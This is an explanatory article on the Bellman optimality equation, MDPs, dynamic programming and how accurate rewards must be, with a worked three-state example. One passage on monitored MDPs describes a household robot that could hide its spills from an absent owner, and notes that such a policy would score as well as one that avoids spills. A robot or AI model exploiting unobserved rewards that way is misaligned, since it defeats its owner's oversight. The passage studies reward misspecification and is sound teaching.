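# The Bellman Optimality Equation and Its Need for a Known or Observed Reward

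## Sequential decisions and the role of the reward

The Bellman optimality equation is a central result in the mathematics of sequential decisions, where someone acts repeatedly and each action affects both the immediate outcome and the situations that follow. It relates the best total reward achievable from one situation to the best totals achievable from the situations that can come next. Using it requires a description of how situations change and a reward, which is a number for what each step is worth. Economists and control engineers use the equation to compute plans, and much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, is based on it.

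Textbook problems usually come with the reward specified. In other problems, someone has to specify or measure it, and the usefulness of the Bellman optimality equation depends on how well they do this.

### The Markov decision process

The standard setting for the equation is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. In an old exercise from control theory that illustrates these, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep an upright pole on it from falling.

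The state describes the situation at one moment. For the cart it is four numbers: the angle of the pole, its angular velocity, the position of the cart and its speed. The actions are the two pushes. The transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Mechanics determines where the cart and pole go, so for each state and action, one next state has probability 1. In other problems the same action in the same state can lead to several states, with probabilities that sum to 1.

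These probabilities may depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. This is the Markov property, and it requires the designer to include in the state all the information needed to predict what happens next. The angle of the pole alone is not enough, because a pole at five degrees may be falling or swinging back up. Once the state also includes the angular velocity, knowing the earlier history does not improve the prediction.

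The reward function, r(s,a), gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s. For the cart, the reward can be 1 if the pole is still up after the step and 0 if it is not. If the reward depends on the next state, r(s,a) is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities: r(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) r(s,a,s′). The reward does not have to describe accurately what anyone wants. A designer who also wants a steady cart has to subtract a penalty for movement, or the optimal controller may shake the cart while keeping the pole up.

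The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It sets the weight of later rewards. The return is the sum of rewards over time, each later one multiplied by a further factor of γ:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35% of its value. A smaller γ makes behaviour more short-sighted. Discounting also keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite. If no reward exceeds 10 in magnitude, no return at γ = 0.9 can exceed 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 in magnitude. Problems that are certain to end don't need discounting and can use γ = 1.

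A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Once the policy is fixed, no decisions remain, so each state has a definite expected return, called its value under that policy.

The optimal value V*(s) is the best expected return that any policy can reach from state s. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s, even if a is a poor choice. The best action in a state is the one with the largest Q*. Rewards are inputs to this calculation and values are its output. An action with a negative reward can still have a high value if it leads to a good state. The Bellman optimality equation relates rewards to values at each state.

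When there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and the transition and reward functions do not change over time, an optimal policy always exists. There may be several, and at least one is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

### Where the framework came from

The framework grew out of operations research in the 1950s. Richard Bellman (1920–1984), an American applied mathematician, began working at the RAND Corporation in 1949, where he developed dynamic programming, the computation of optimal values from a given model. He first stated the principle behind the equation in a 1953 RAND report, and his book *Dynamic Programming* followed in 1957. Lloyd Shapley also published a paper on stochastic games in 1953. An MDP is a stochastic game with a single player, so Shapley's paper already contained one of the main methods for solving MDPs as a special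 case, though people recognised this only later. "Markov" refers to the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied chains of random events that involved no decisions.

In one early application, Ronald Howard set out to optimise the mailing of Sears catalogues. The reward in such a business problem is money, and an analyst can enter it into the model before computing anything. Reinforcement learning later applied the same model to harder problems, in which the learner has to discover the transition probabilities and rewards from experience.

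### Three states in a row

An MDP with three states is enough to show most of what the reward does. The example here is adapted from a diagram in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) and has states A, B and C in a row. In the diagram, the arrows between A and B are labelled +2 and −10, and those between B and C are labelled −1 and +1. The direction given to each number and the discount factor γ = 0.9 are choices made for this example, not taken from the paper.

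| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| A to B | +2 |
| B to A | −10 |
| B to C | −1 |
| C to B | +1 |

Moves always succeed. The only move from A or C is to B. Only B offers a choice, so the only two deterministic policies are to always go from B to A or to always go from B to C.

From B, a round trip through C earns −1 and then +1, which is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 after discounting. Each further round trip starts two steps later and so counts for 0.81 as much as the one before. Repeating the trip forever therefore gives a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.81), or about −0.53. A round trip through A is worth −10 + 0.9 × 2 = −8.2, and repeating it forever gives about −43.2. Going to C is better, even though its return is also negative and the largest reward in the table, +2, comes from the trip through A. Under the better policy, a process that starts in A collects the +2 once and never returns to A.

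Parisi and colleagues state that, in their version, moving between B and C is optimal when γ is large enough. With the directions in the table, it is optimal for every γ, because −10 + 2γ is always less than −1 + γ.

If the penalty for moving from B to A were 1 instead of 10 and the rest of the model stayed the same, the round trip through A would come to −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, and always going to A would be the better policy. Going to A becomes the better choice when the penalty drops below 1.9. The states, actions and transitions are the same above and below that threshold, so they are not enough to determine the right move at B. A rough idea of the reward can still be enough to choose well. For example, moving to C is the better choice whether the penalty is 3 or 300, although the two penalties give very different action values for the move to A.

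### Three kinds of access to the reward

The reward function is part of the definition of an MDP, but an algorithm may not have access to all of it. Methods for solving MDPs differ mainly in how much of the reward function they assume is available.

A reward is known when the whole reward function is available to the algorithm before it acts. This is the case in board games such as chess, where the rules determine the result of every finished game. A programmer can assign +1 to a win, 0 to a draw and −1 to a loss, and the program can then score any final position, including positions that no game has ever reached. If the reward is known in the three-state example, the algorithm has the table from the start and can rule out the move to A without making it. The transitions may still be unknown, as in chess, where the rules don't determine which move the opponent will play.

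A reward is observed when the algorithm lacks the reward function but receives a number after each transition. A cleaning robot whose sensor weighs the dust collected at each step gets a score for what it has just done, but not for what it might have done instead. In the example with states A, B and C, a learner that moves from B to C receives −1 and learns nothing about the −10 on the other side until it makes the bad move. Four moves are enough to learn every reward here, because the rewards are certain and the walk A, B, C, B, A passes over all four arrows. With random rewards, each number is a single draw, so the learner must average over many visits to approach r(s,a). Anyone with the function can generate as many observations as they like, but observations give only an estimate of the function, and only for moves that have been tried.

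Most reinforcement learning assumes this second kind of access. Parisi and colleagues start from a definition of an MDP in which the learner knows neither the transition function nor the reward function, but observes a reward at every step. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states the same convention: "It is assumed that the agent always observes the rewards."

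An unobserved reward counts toward the goal, but the learner does not see it. Parisi and colleagues describe a household robot that does chores and gets feedback from its owner and some sensors in the home, positive for clean dishes and negative for spilled water. If the robot spills water in the kitchen while the owner is out and no sensor covers the room, it observes no reward, which is usually written ⊥. The spill still counts against the goal as much as it would if the owner were there.

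An unobserved reward, ⊥, is different from a reward of zero. In chess, every move before the last earns zero, and a learner that receives those zeros observes the true reward for each move. Researchers call such rewards sparse. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes them from unobservable rewards because a sparse reward is always observable, even if it is rarely informative. In the three-state example, a reward of 0 for the move from B to A would mean that the move brings neither gain nor penalty, whereas ⊥ is compatible with rewards of −10, 0 and +50.

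An unobserved reward also differs from a hidden state. A robot with poor cameras may not know which room it is in, and researchers model that case as a partially observable MDP. The household robot knows that it is in the kitchen and that there is water on the floor, but it can't observe how the water affects its reward.

Within a single task, the reward can be observable at some times and not at others. If the owner is home in the evening but away during the day, the agent may receive a number for an action in the evening but none for the same action during the day. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* lists several causes of unobserved rewards, including absent human observers, limited or broken sensors, and rewards that become inaccessible once a system is in use. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*,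 likewise hold that rewards are not fully observable in many real settings.

### The reward that defines the task and the number the learner receives

The household robot example, unlike those of chess and the dust sensor, requires distinguishing two meanings of "reward": the number that defines the task, by which a policy counts as good or bad, and the number that reaches the learner. In Parisi and colleagues' framework, the environment generates a reward after every action, and a separate process, which they call the monitor, determines what the learner sees of it. The monitor does not affect the reward that the environment generates.

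Parisi and colleagues consider dropping the distinction and defining the reward as whatever number the robot receives, but they reject this. Under that definition, the robot would be penalized for the spill only later, when the owner comes home to a wet floor. Delayed penalties are routine in an MDP, but this one may never come, because the water may dry before the owner returns or the robot may spill only where the owner will not notice. Even when the penalty does come, it depends on something that happened hours earlier, so the state has to carry a long record of past actions for the Markov property to hold.

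The dried-water case seems the more damaging of the two. If the received number fully defined the task, a policy that hides its spills would be just as good as one that avoids them, and no owner would agree to that. The Bellman equation has a solution for either choice of number, so the person who sets the task has to decide which one expresses its purpose.

The received reward can also differ from the reward that defines the task when the learner receives a number at every step. Practitioners often clip rewards to the range from −1 to +1, and Parisi and colleagues point out how this affects their diagram. In the adapted version, the +2 becomes +1 and the −10 becomes −1, so a round trip from B yields −1 followed by +1 whichever way it goes. Both policies have a return of about −0.53 under the clipped rewards, but one of them has a return of −43.2 under the rewards that define the task. The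 learner's record is complete, yet more experience with the same clipped signal would not reveal the difference.

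## The Bellman optimality equation step by step

With three states, comparing the two policies was enough to find the right move at B. This quickly becomes impractical as states are added, since thirty states with two actions each already allow 2³⁰ deterministic policies, more than a billion. The Bellman optimality equation compares single actions, one state at a time, instead of whole policies.

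### From the return to the equation

Every term of the return after the first contains at least one factor γ, so γ can come out in front:

return = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + γ²r₄ + …)

The bracket is the return from the next step onward. By the Markov property, what can happen from then on depends only on the next state s′ and later actions. The decision maker therefore faces the same problem again, starting from s′, so the best expected value of the bracket is V*(s′).

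Suppose the first action in state s is a. It earns r(s,a) on average and leads to each next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). If all later actions are the best possible, the expected return is

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states. Only the choice of a remains, and the best choice is the action with the largest Q*, so V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a). Combining the two lines gives the Bellman optimality equation:

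V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The bracket contains the expected reward of the step plus the discounted average value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, so a problem with 50 states has 50 equations and 50 unknown values.

The same substitution in the other direction removes V* and leaves an equation for Q* alone:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′)

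Here a′ is the action taken in the next state. This form has one equation for each state-action pair. The maximum is inside the average because the decision maker chooses a′ after observing the next state, s′.

Control engineers often use costs instead of rewards. UCSB's *Dynamic Programming Lecture #15* splits off the first cost in the same way and derives the same equation, with a minimum in place of the maximum.

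The derivation is based on Bellman's principle of optimality, which Wu (2024) quotes in *Reinforcement Learning* from Bellman's 1957 book. In an optimal plan, whatever the first state and first decision are, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that the first decision produces. If they weren't, replacing them with better ones would improve the whole plan.

A policy may remember its entire history and act differently in s′ depending on how it got there, so the use of V*(s′) in the derivation needs justification. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, proves the equation with such policies included by showing that V*(s) is neither above nor below the right-hand side. It can't be above because any policy, whatever it remembers, earns at most V*(s′) from the state it reaches after one step. To show that it can't be below, Szepesvári constructs a policy that takes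 the maximising first action and then, from whichever s′ it reaches, follows a policy within ε of the best return there. This policy falls short of the right-hand side by at most γε, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

V* appears on both sides of the equation, so it is defined in terms of itself. In a problem with a fixed last step, the final values are the final rewards, and the values for earlier steps follow by working backwards. A discounted problem has no fixed last step to start from. Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Discounted MDP*, rules out backward induction because the horizon is random, which fits a common reading of γ as the chance that the process continues for one more step. All the values therefore have to satisfy the equations at the same time.

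### The linear equation for a fixed policy

A similar equation holds for any fixed policy π, good or bad. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s, its values satisfy

V^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) ]

where the outer sum runs over actions. An average over the policy's own choices has taken the place of the maximum. The unknowns now appear only multiplied by constants and added, so the system is linear and school algebra solves it. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the solution as a single matrix formula, V^π = (I − γL)⁻¹ r^π, where L contains the transition probabilities under the policy, r^π its expected reward in each state, and I is the identity matrix.

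For the policy that always goes from B to A, the three linear equations give values of −36.84 for A, −43.16 for B and −37.84 for C. These values are correct for that policy, but they do not satisfy the optimality equation. At B, moving to C once and then following the policy would earn −1 + 0.9 × (−37.84) = −35.06, which is more than −43.16. The value at B is therefore less than the maximum on the right-hand side, so the policy is not optimal.

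The maximum also rules out a matrix formula for V*. If we knew the maximizing action in each state, the optimality equation would reduce to the linear one, but finding those actions is the original problem.

### Solving the example by hand

In the three-state example the transitions are certain, so each average over next states has a single term. States A and C have only one move, so no maximum appears in their equations:

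V*(A) = 2 + 0.9 V*(B)

V*(C) = 1 + 0.9 V*(B)

V*(B) = max of [ −10 + 0.9 V*(A) ] and [ −1 + 0.9 V*(C) ]

Substituting the first two lines into the third leaves one unknown:

V*(B) = max of [ −8.2 + 0.81 V*(B) ] and [ −0.1 + 0.81 V*(B) ]

Both options contain the same term 0.81 V*(B), so the second is larger whatever V*(B) is. The equation becomes V*(B) = −0.1 + 0.81 V*(B), which gives V*(B) = −0.1/0.19 = −0.526. We can then calculate the other two values directly from V*(B).

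| State | V* | Action values |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.526 | to B: 1.526 |
| B | −0.526 | to C: −0.526; to A: −8.626 |
| C | 0.526 | to B: 0.526 |

The value −8.626 for the move to A comes from −10 + 0.9 × 1.526. It is much higher than −43.16, the value of starting in B and always going to A, because Q* includes the bad move once, followed by optimal actions, whereas the fixed policy repeats it on every visit to B.

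### Why there is exactly one solution

In this example the algebra left no room for a second solution. The general argument treats the right-hand side of the equation as an operator, T, which takes any table v with one number per state and returns a new table:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

A solution of the Bellman optimality equation is a table that T leaves unchanged. The gap d between two tables v and w is the largest difference between their values in any state.

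Szepesvári breaks T into three operations and tracks how each affects the gap d, the largest difference between two value tables. The first operation averages over next states, which cannot widen the gap, because numbers that differ by at most d have averages that differ by at most d. The second multiplies by γ and adds r(s,a). The reward is the same for both tables, so it cancels out of the difference, leaving a gap of at most γd. The third takes the maximum over actions. This cannot widen the gap either, because if two lists differ by at most γd entry by entry, so do their largest entries. Applying T therefore shrinks the gap to at most γ times its original size, which makes T a contraction. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove the same property for the Q* form in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

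In the example, T turns the table (0, 0, 0) for A, B and C into (2, −1, 1), and the table (10, 10, 10) into (11, 8, 10). The gap between corresponding entries of the two tables falls from 10 to 9.

Suppose two tables both solve the equation, with a gap of d between them. T changes neither, so the gap after applying T is still d, but it must also be at most γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0, and the two tables are the same. A solution always exists. When T is applied repeatedly, starting from any table, each change is at most γ times the previous one, so the tables converge to a limit that T leaves unchanged. Dynamic programming turns this procedure into an algorithm.

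Without discounting, the argument fails, and the result can fail too. With γ = 1, the round trip through C in the example earns exactly zero, so the equation for B becomes V(B) = max of [ −8 + V(B) ] and [ 0 + V(B) ]. Every number satisfies this equation, so it does not determine V(B).

The contraction also lets us check an approximate answer without knowing the exact one. If the two sides of the equation differ by at most δ in every state, the estimated values are within δ/(1 − γ) of V*. For the rounded values in the table above, the two sides differ by about 0.0006, so each value is within 0.006 of the true one. At γ = 0.99, the same difference would only guarantee that each value is within 0.06.

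### Why acting greedily on the solution is optimal

A policy is greedy with respect to a table of values v if, in every state s, it picks an action a that maximises r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′). This expression calculates one step ahead and uses the table for the value of everything after that.

Looking only one step ahead is short-sighted with most value tables. Suppose the penalty for moving from B to A is 1.5. This is below the threshold of 1.9, so moving to A is the better policy. With a table of zeros, the greedy policy compares −1.5 with −1 and moves to C. The optimal values for this penalty are 3.421 for A, 1.579 for B and 2.421 for C. With these values, moving to A is worth −1.5 + 0.9 × 3.421 = 1.579 and moving to C is worth 1.179, so the greedy policy correctly moves to A.

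A policy π that is greedy with respect to V* is always optimal. Since π always picks a maximising action, the expected value of its one-step reward plus the discounted V* of the next state equals V*. V* therefore satisfies the linear equation for π. The contraction argument applies to that equation too, so its only solution is the value of π. The value of π is then V*, and no policy can do better from any state.

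The converse also holds among policies that depend only on the current state. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states that such a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy with respect to V*. If several actions tie for the maximum, a greedy policy may pick any of them or choose among them at random. Grand-Clément proves that even policies that use the full history cannot beat a greedy policy.

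*A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the optimal values alone do not determine the policy. Someone at B who knew only the values, 1.526 for A and 0.526 for C, would probably go to A, the neighbour with the higher value, and incur the penalty of 10. Choosing correctly from V* also requires the rewards and transition probabilities for the next step. Q* already includes both, so the greedy action is just the one with the largest entry for the current state, which Wu lists as the benefit of Q*.

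### The reward term

The transition probabilities give the likelihood of each next state but express no preference among states. The values V*(s′) on the right-hand side do express a preference, but they come from the same equation one step later and so consist of later rewards. The discount factor γ can change which policy is best, since with the penalty of 1.5, going to A is better only if γ is above 0.5. But γ only sets how much later rewards count, so the task enters the equation only through r(s,a). *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* relies on the same point when it treats the reward as a sufficient description of the agent's task.

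For a fixed policy, Grand-Clément also writes the return as a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weight of each pair (s,a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy uses it. If the process starts in B and always moves to C and back, the move from B to C has weight 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.263, and the move back has weight 4.737. The return is 5.263 × (−1) + 4.737 × 1 = −0.526, as before. The transitions and the policy determine the weights, and the rewards do not affect them.

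The penalty of 10 has weight zero in this sum because the optimal policy never incurs it, so raising the penalty leaves every entry of V* unchanged. A low enough penalty would change the policy, however, so proving that a policy is optimal requires at least a bound on the rewards of moves it never makes.

Setting r(s,a) = 0 everywhere removes the task but leaves the states, actions and transitions fully specified. The contraction argument does not depend on the reward, so the equation still has a unique solution, which is V* = 0 in every state. All action values are zero too, so every action ties for the maximum. Every policy is therefore greedy and hence optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* also notes, and the solution gives no guidance on what to do.

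All policies also tie if every action in every state has a reward of 1, because each value is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The optimal policy depends only on differences between rewards. Grand-Clément states the general rule that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Adding 10 to every reward in the example raises every value by 100, and moving to C remains the better choice by the same margin of 8.1. The rule about adding a constant assumes that the process runs forever. If a task can end and rewards stop at that point, adding a positive constant to the reward for every step gives the decision maker a reason to prolong the task. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking of policies, so a sign error in the reward table would make going to A optimal in the example.

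The equation holds for any reward function, even an unknown one, but solving it directly requires knowing the reward values. Chen and colleagues assume for simplicity that the learner knows the whole reward function in advance, and add that this assumption can often be relaxed considerably.

### What the form presupposes

Writing a task as r(s,a) requires several assumptions that may not hold for every goal. One is that the reward at each step is a single number. A designer who cares about both speed and safety must therefore decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one accident. Without that decision, the maximum in the equation has no meaning.

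The reward may depend on the current state and action and, by averaging over possible next states, on the next state, but not on the past. Suppose the three states are rooms and a guard in B should visit A and C alternately. For any reward function on these three states, some policy that always makes the same move at B is optimal, so alternating can at best tie with it. The designer can get around this by splitting B into two states, "in B, coming from A" and "in B, coming from C", though this makes the problem larger.

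Rewards also have to add up over time, because the first step of the derivation, taking γ out of the bracket, works only for a sum. For example, if damage to a pipe depends on the peak pressure, adding up the pressures doesn't measure the damage. A per-step reward can express it only if the state includes the peak pressure so far.

The equation ranks policies by their average return. Grand-Clément stresses that the discounted sum of rewards is a random quantity, and two policies with the same average can carry very different risks. The equation gives the same value to a guaranteed return of 10 and an even chance of 0 or 20, even if a return of 0 would be unacceptable to the person who set the task.

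## Dynamic programming and the full reward table

The two standard dynamic programming procedures are value iteration, which applies the operator T repeatedly, and policy iteration. Both need the complete reward table before they start.

### Value iteration

Value iteration takes four inputs: the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the reward table r(s,a), the discount factor γ and a tolerance ε, which is the largest loss of value that the user will accept. It has four steps:

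1. Set v(s) = 0 in every state s.
2. In every state s, compute the new value, which is the maximum over a of r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).
3. If any value has changed by ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) or more, repeat step 2 with the new table.
4. Otherwise stop, and output the greedy policy for the latest table.

Each pass through step 2 is one sweep. To find the maximum, the program has to look up r(s,a) for every action in every state, including actions that the final policy never takes. Step 4 looks up the same entries again to compare the actions.

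In the three-state example, the sweeps produce these tables:

| Sweep | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.91 | −0.91 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.181 | −0.181 | 0.181 |
| Limit | 1.526 | −0.526 | 0.526 |

In the first sweep, the old values are all zero, so each new value is the largest immediate reward. In the second, the program compares −10 + 0.9 × 2 = −8.2 with −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 at B and keeps the larger value, −0.1. After n sweeps from zero, each entry is the best return over n steps. The values alternate around the limit because an odd number of steps from B ends with a move to C, before the +1 for returning. Each sweep multiplies the distance to V* by 0.9, from 0.474 after the first sweep to 0.426 after the second and 0.384 after the third.

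When transitions are uncertain, a sweep also averages over next states. Wu uses the example of parking on an icy grid, where the parking spot has a reward of 1 and the pothole below it has a reward of −100. The car goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slides to either side with probability 0.1 each. Wu initializes the state values to the rewards instead of zeros. Driving from the pothole straight toward the spot then scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.2, because the car may slide against a wall and stay in the pothole. Driving left has only a 10% chance of reaching the spot but scores 0.1, so it ranks higher after the first sweep.

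Seoul National University's *Infinite Horizon Problems* (2020) proves that the stopping rule in step 3 yields a policy within ε of optimal in every state. With ε = 0.1, the example stops after 51 sweeps. Szepesvári's lecture notes *Dynamic Programming* use a stricter rule with a second factor of 1 − γ, which would take 73 sweeps. The greedy policy for the table of zeros was already correct, since the choice at B was between −10 and −1, so the later sweeps only make the values accurate and guarantee the result.

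Szepesvári's notes also bound the number of sweeps in advance. H log(2H² r_max/ε) sweeps are enough, where H = 1/(1 − γ) and r_max is the largest reward in magnitude. The bound is 99 sweeps for the example and about 1,450 if γ rises to 0.99. In *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, Feinberg and He (2020) prove bounds on the number of operations, and these bounds also depend on the magnitude of the rewards.

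With S states and A actions, a sweep takes on the order of S²A operations, according to Wu. The transition table has S²A entries and the reward table only SA, so a problem with 50 states and 4 actions has 10,000 transition probabilities and 200 rewards. Chen and Wang (2017) prove in *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems* that any algorithm needs at least on the order of S²A time to reliably find a good policy from these tables. They construct pairs of problems with identical rewards that differ in where a single action leads. In one problem, the action leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, and in the other, to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. An algorithm that skips a large part of the transition table will probably miss the difference. Missing a single reward can matter just as much if that reward could be large.

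### Policy iteration

Policy iteration uses the same model but works with whole policies. It starts from any policy and computes that policy's values by solving a set of linear equations. It then forms the greedy policy for those values, keeping the current action if there is a tie. If the policy hasn't changed, the procedure stops and returns it. Otherwise it repeats both steps with the new policy.

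Suppose the first policy in the example always goes from B to A. As before, moving to C once is worth −35.06, compared with −43.16 for going to A, so the greedy step switches to C. The second evaluation gives the optimal values. C is still the greedy choice under these values, so the policy stays the same and the procedure stops.

A switch never makes the policy worse. By construction, following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is at least as good as following the old one throughout. Repeating this comparison at each later step shows that following the new policy throughout is also at least as good. RL Theory's *Policy Iteration* uses this argument to show that the distance to V* shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so the procedure must end.

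Szepesvári proves in his notes that policy iteration needs no more rounds than value iteration to reach the same accuracy when both start from the values of the same policy. But each round of policy iteration takes more computation because it solves S linear equations. For a fixed discount factor, policy iteration finds an exactly optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in S and A, while value iteration has no such polynomial bound. Policy iteration's advantage is less clear if a nearly optimal policy is good enough.

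Both methods need the transition probabilities and the immediate rewards, so *Dynamic Programming* restricts them to problems where the complete model is available. Linear programming, the third classical approach, has the same requirement. It finds the smallest values that satisfy v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state and action, so each reward appears in one of its constraints.

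### One missing entry

If the reward x for the move from B to A is missing from the table, value iteration cannot complete its first sweep, because it has to find the larger of x and −1. The round trip through A is worth x + 1.8 and the one through C is worth −0.1, so the best move from B is to A if x is above −1.9 and to C if x is below it. If x is exactly −1.9, both moves are optimal.

The dynamics alone cannot determine which case holds. If A and C swap names, the states, moves and transition probabilities stay the same, so a method that uses only these has no basis for choosing one neighbour over the other. The three known rewards break the symmetry, but they only place the threshold at −1.9, and x could be on either side of it.

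Filling the gap with zero is also a guess about the reward. With x = 0, the program sends the process to A and predicts a value of 9.474 at B. If the true reward is −10, the actual value is −43.158. A guess on the wrong side of the threshold loses |x + 1.9|/0.19 at B, where x is the true reward, so the loss is unbounded unless x is bounded. The loss is 42.6 for choosing A when the true reward is −10, and 273 for choosing C when it is +50.

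The exact value of x is unnecessary, though, if a rough range already places it on one side of the threshold. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this to reduce the number of expensive questions put to people. Its method asks about rewards that would distinguish between the policies that could still be optimal, instead of trying to learn every reward equally well. In the paper's illustration, it solves a task with 2 reward queries, while a method that asks about every item needs 4.

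### How accurate the rewards must be

Suppose every entry is present, but each may be wrong by up to ε. Let r be the true reward table and r̂ the table that the program uses, with |r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)| ≤ ε for every state and action. The transitions are correct. The policy that is optimal for r̂ then loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)

in true value, in any state, compared with the best policy.

The first step of the proof is to compute the value of a fixed policy with both reward tables. The transitions are the same, so the expected rewards at each step differ by at most ε. With discounting, the two values differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

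The second step compares π*, the optimal policy for the true table, with π̂, the optimal policy for the wrong one. Switching from the true table to the wrong one lowers the value of π* by at most ε/(1 − γ). Because π̂ is optimal in the wrong table, its value there is at least that of π*. Switching back lowers the value of π̂ by at most another ε/(1 − γ). The true value of π̂ is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of π*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this three-part comparison for models that may also have wrong transitions. *Model approximation* (2024) reaches the same bound by comparing the Bellman operators of the two models.

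The three-state example shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. Under the true rewards, the round trip from B through A is worth −8.2 and the one through C is worth −0.1, a difference of 8.1. If all four rewards are wrong by ε in the most harmful directions, the difference shrinks by ε(1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9) = 3.8ε. The wrong policy looks better only when ε exceeds 8.1/3.8, or about 2.13, so any table with smaller errors leads to the correct policy. At that threshold, the bound on the loss is 2 × 2.13/0.1 = 42.6, which equals the value lost at B by going to A.

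If the error is concentrated in one entry, the bound can be far larger than the actual loss. Clipping the rewards to the range from −1 to +1 changes the −10 by 9, so the bound allows a loss of 180. The actual loss can't exceed 42.6, because the example has only two deterministic policies. The bound is larger because it also covers the case in which the reward is wrong by ε at every step.

The required accuracy also depends on the discount factor. To keep the loss below 1, each reward must be correct to within 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and to within 0.005 at γ = 0.99. A designer who gives more weight to distant rewards has to specify the rewards more precisely, because errors at later steps count for more.

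Errors in the transitions can do more damage than errors in the rewards. The simulation lemma, a standard result on imperfect models, bounds the difference in the value of a fixed policy by

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

for rewards between 0 and 1. Here ε_R is the reward error, and ε_T is the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. The transition term has a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), because a wrong step leads to a wrong state and so affects everything after it. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) restates the lemma for larger rewards, where the transition term grows in proportion to the largest reward. The effect of an error in the dynamics therefore depends on the rewards as well.

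Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates how much error incorrect transitions can cause. Suppose a model misplaces 2% of the probability at each step and γ is 0.99. The lemma's bound on the error is 198, although no value can exceed 100. The bound is this high because the usual proof adds another 2% at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr lower the bound to 66.4 by tracking how much the true and estimated state distributions still overlap. Their formula reduces to ε_R/(1 − γ) when the transitions are correct, so the reward term is unchanged.

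People sometimes know the rewards better than any other part of the model. *Model approximation* considers a firm deciding how much stock to hold. The firm knows its costs, so ε is zero, and any loss comes from a wrong forecast of demand.

### What the dynamics alone provide

In Grand-Clément's weighted sum, the value of a policy is its discounted visit counts multiplied by the rewards, and computing the counts requires no reward. The cycle between B and A has the same timing as the one between B and C, so its two moves have the same counts, 5.263 and 4.737. Only the rewards differ, and they make the cycle's value 5.263 × (−10) + 4.737 × 2 = −43.158 instead of −0.526.

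Collecting the counts for every starting state gives a square table called the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For the policy that always goes from B to C, it looks like this:

| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.737 | 4.263 |
| B | 0 | 5.263 | 4.737 |
| C | 0 | 4.737 | 5.263 |

Each row sums to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). Under this policy the reward is 2 in A, −1 in B and 1 in C, so the first row gives 2 − 4.737 + 4.263 = 1.526, the value of A. If the reward in C changes from 1 to 5, three multiplications per row give the new values without further sweeps. The table is the matrix (I − γL)⁻¹ from the formula for the values of a fixed policy. In lectures at the University of Washington, Jamieson likewise writes action values as such a matrix multiplied by r.

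Each column of the table solves a Bellman equation. The column for C contains the policy's values under an artificial reward of 1 in C and 0 elsewhere. Any method for computing a policy's values can therefore also compute the successor representation, without using the task's reward.

These counts belong to one policy. They can evaluate that policy under any reward, but a new reward may make another policy optimal. In the example, storing the counts for both deterministic policies solves the problem for every reward table. With thirty states and two actions in each, this would require more than a billion tables of counts. A compromise is to store the counts for a few policies and, in each state, take the action with the highest value under any of them. Szepesvári's notes prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one, but it may not be optimal.

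### Exploring before the reward is available

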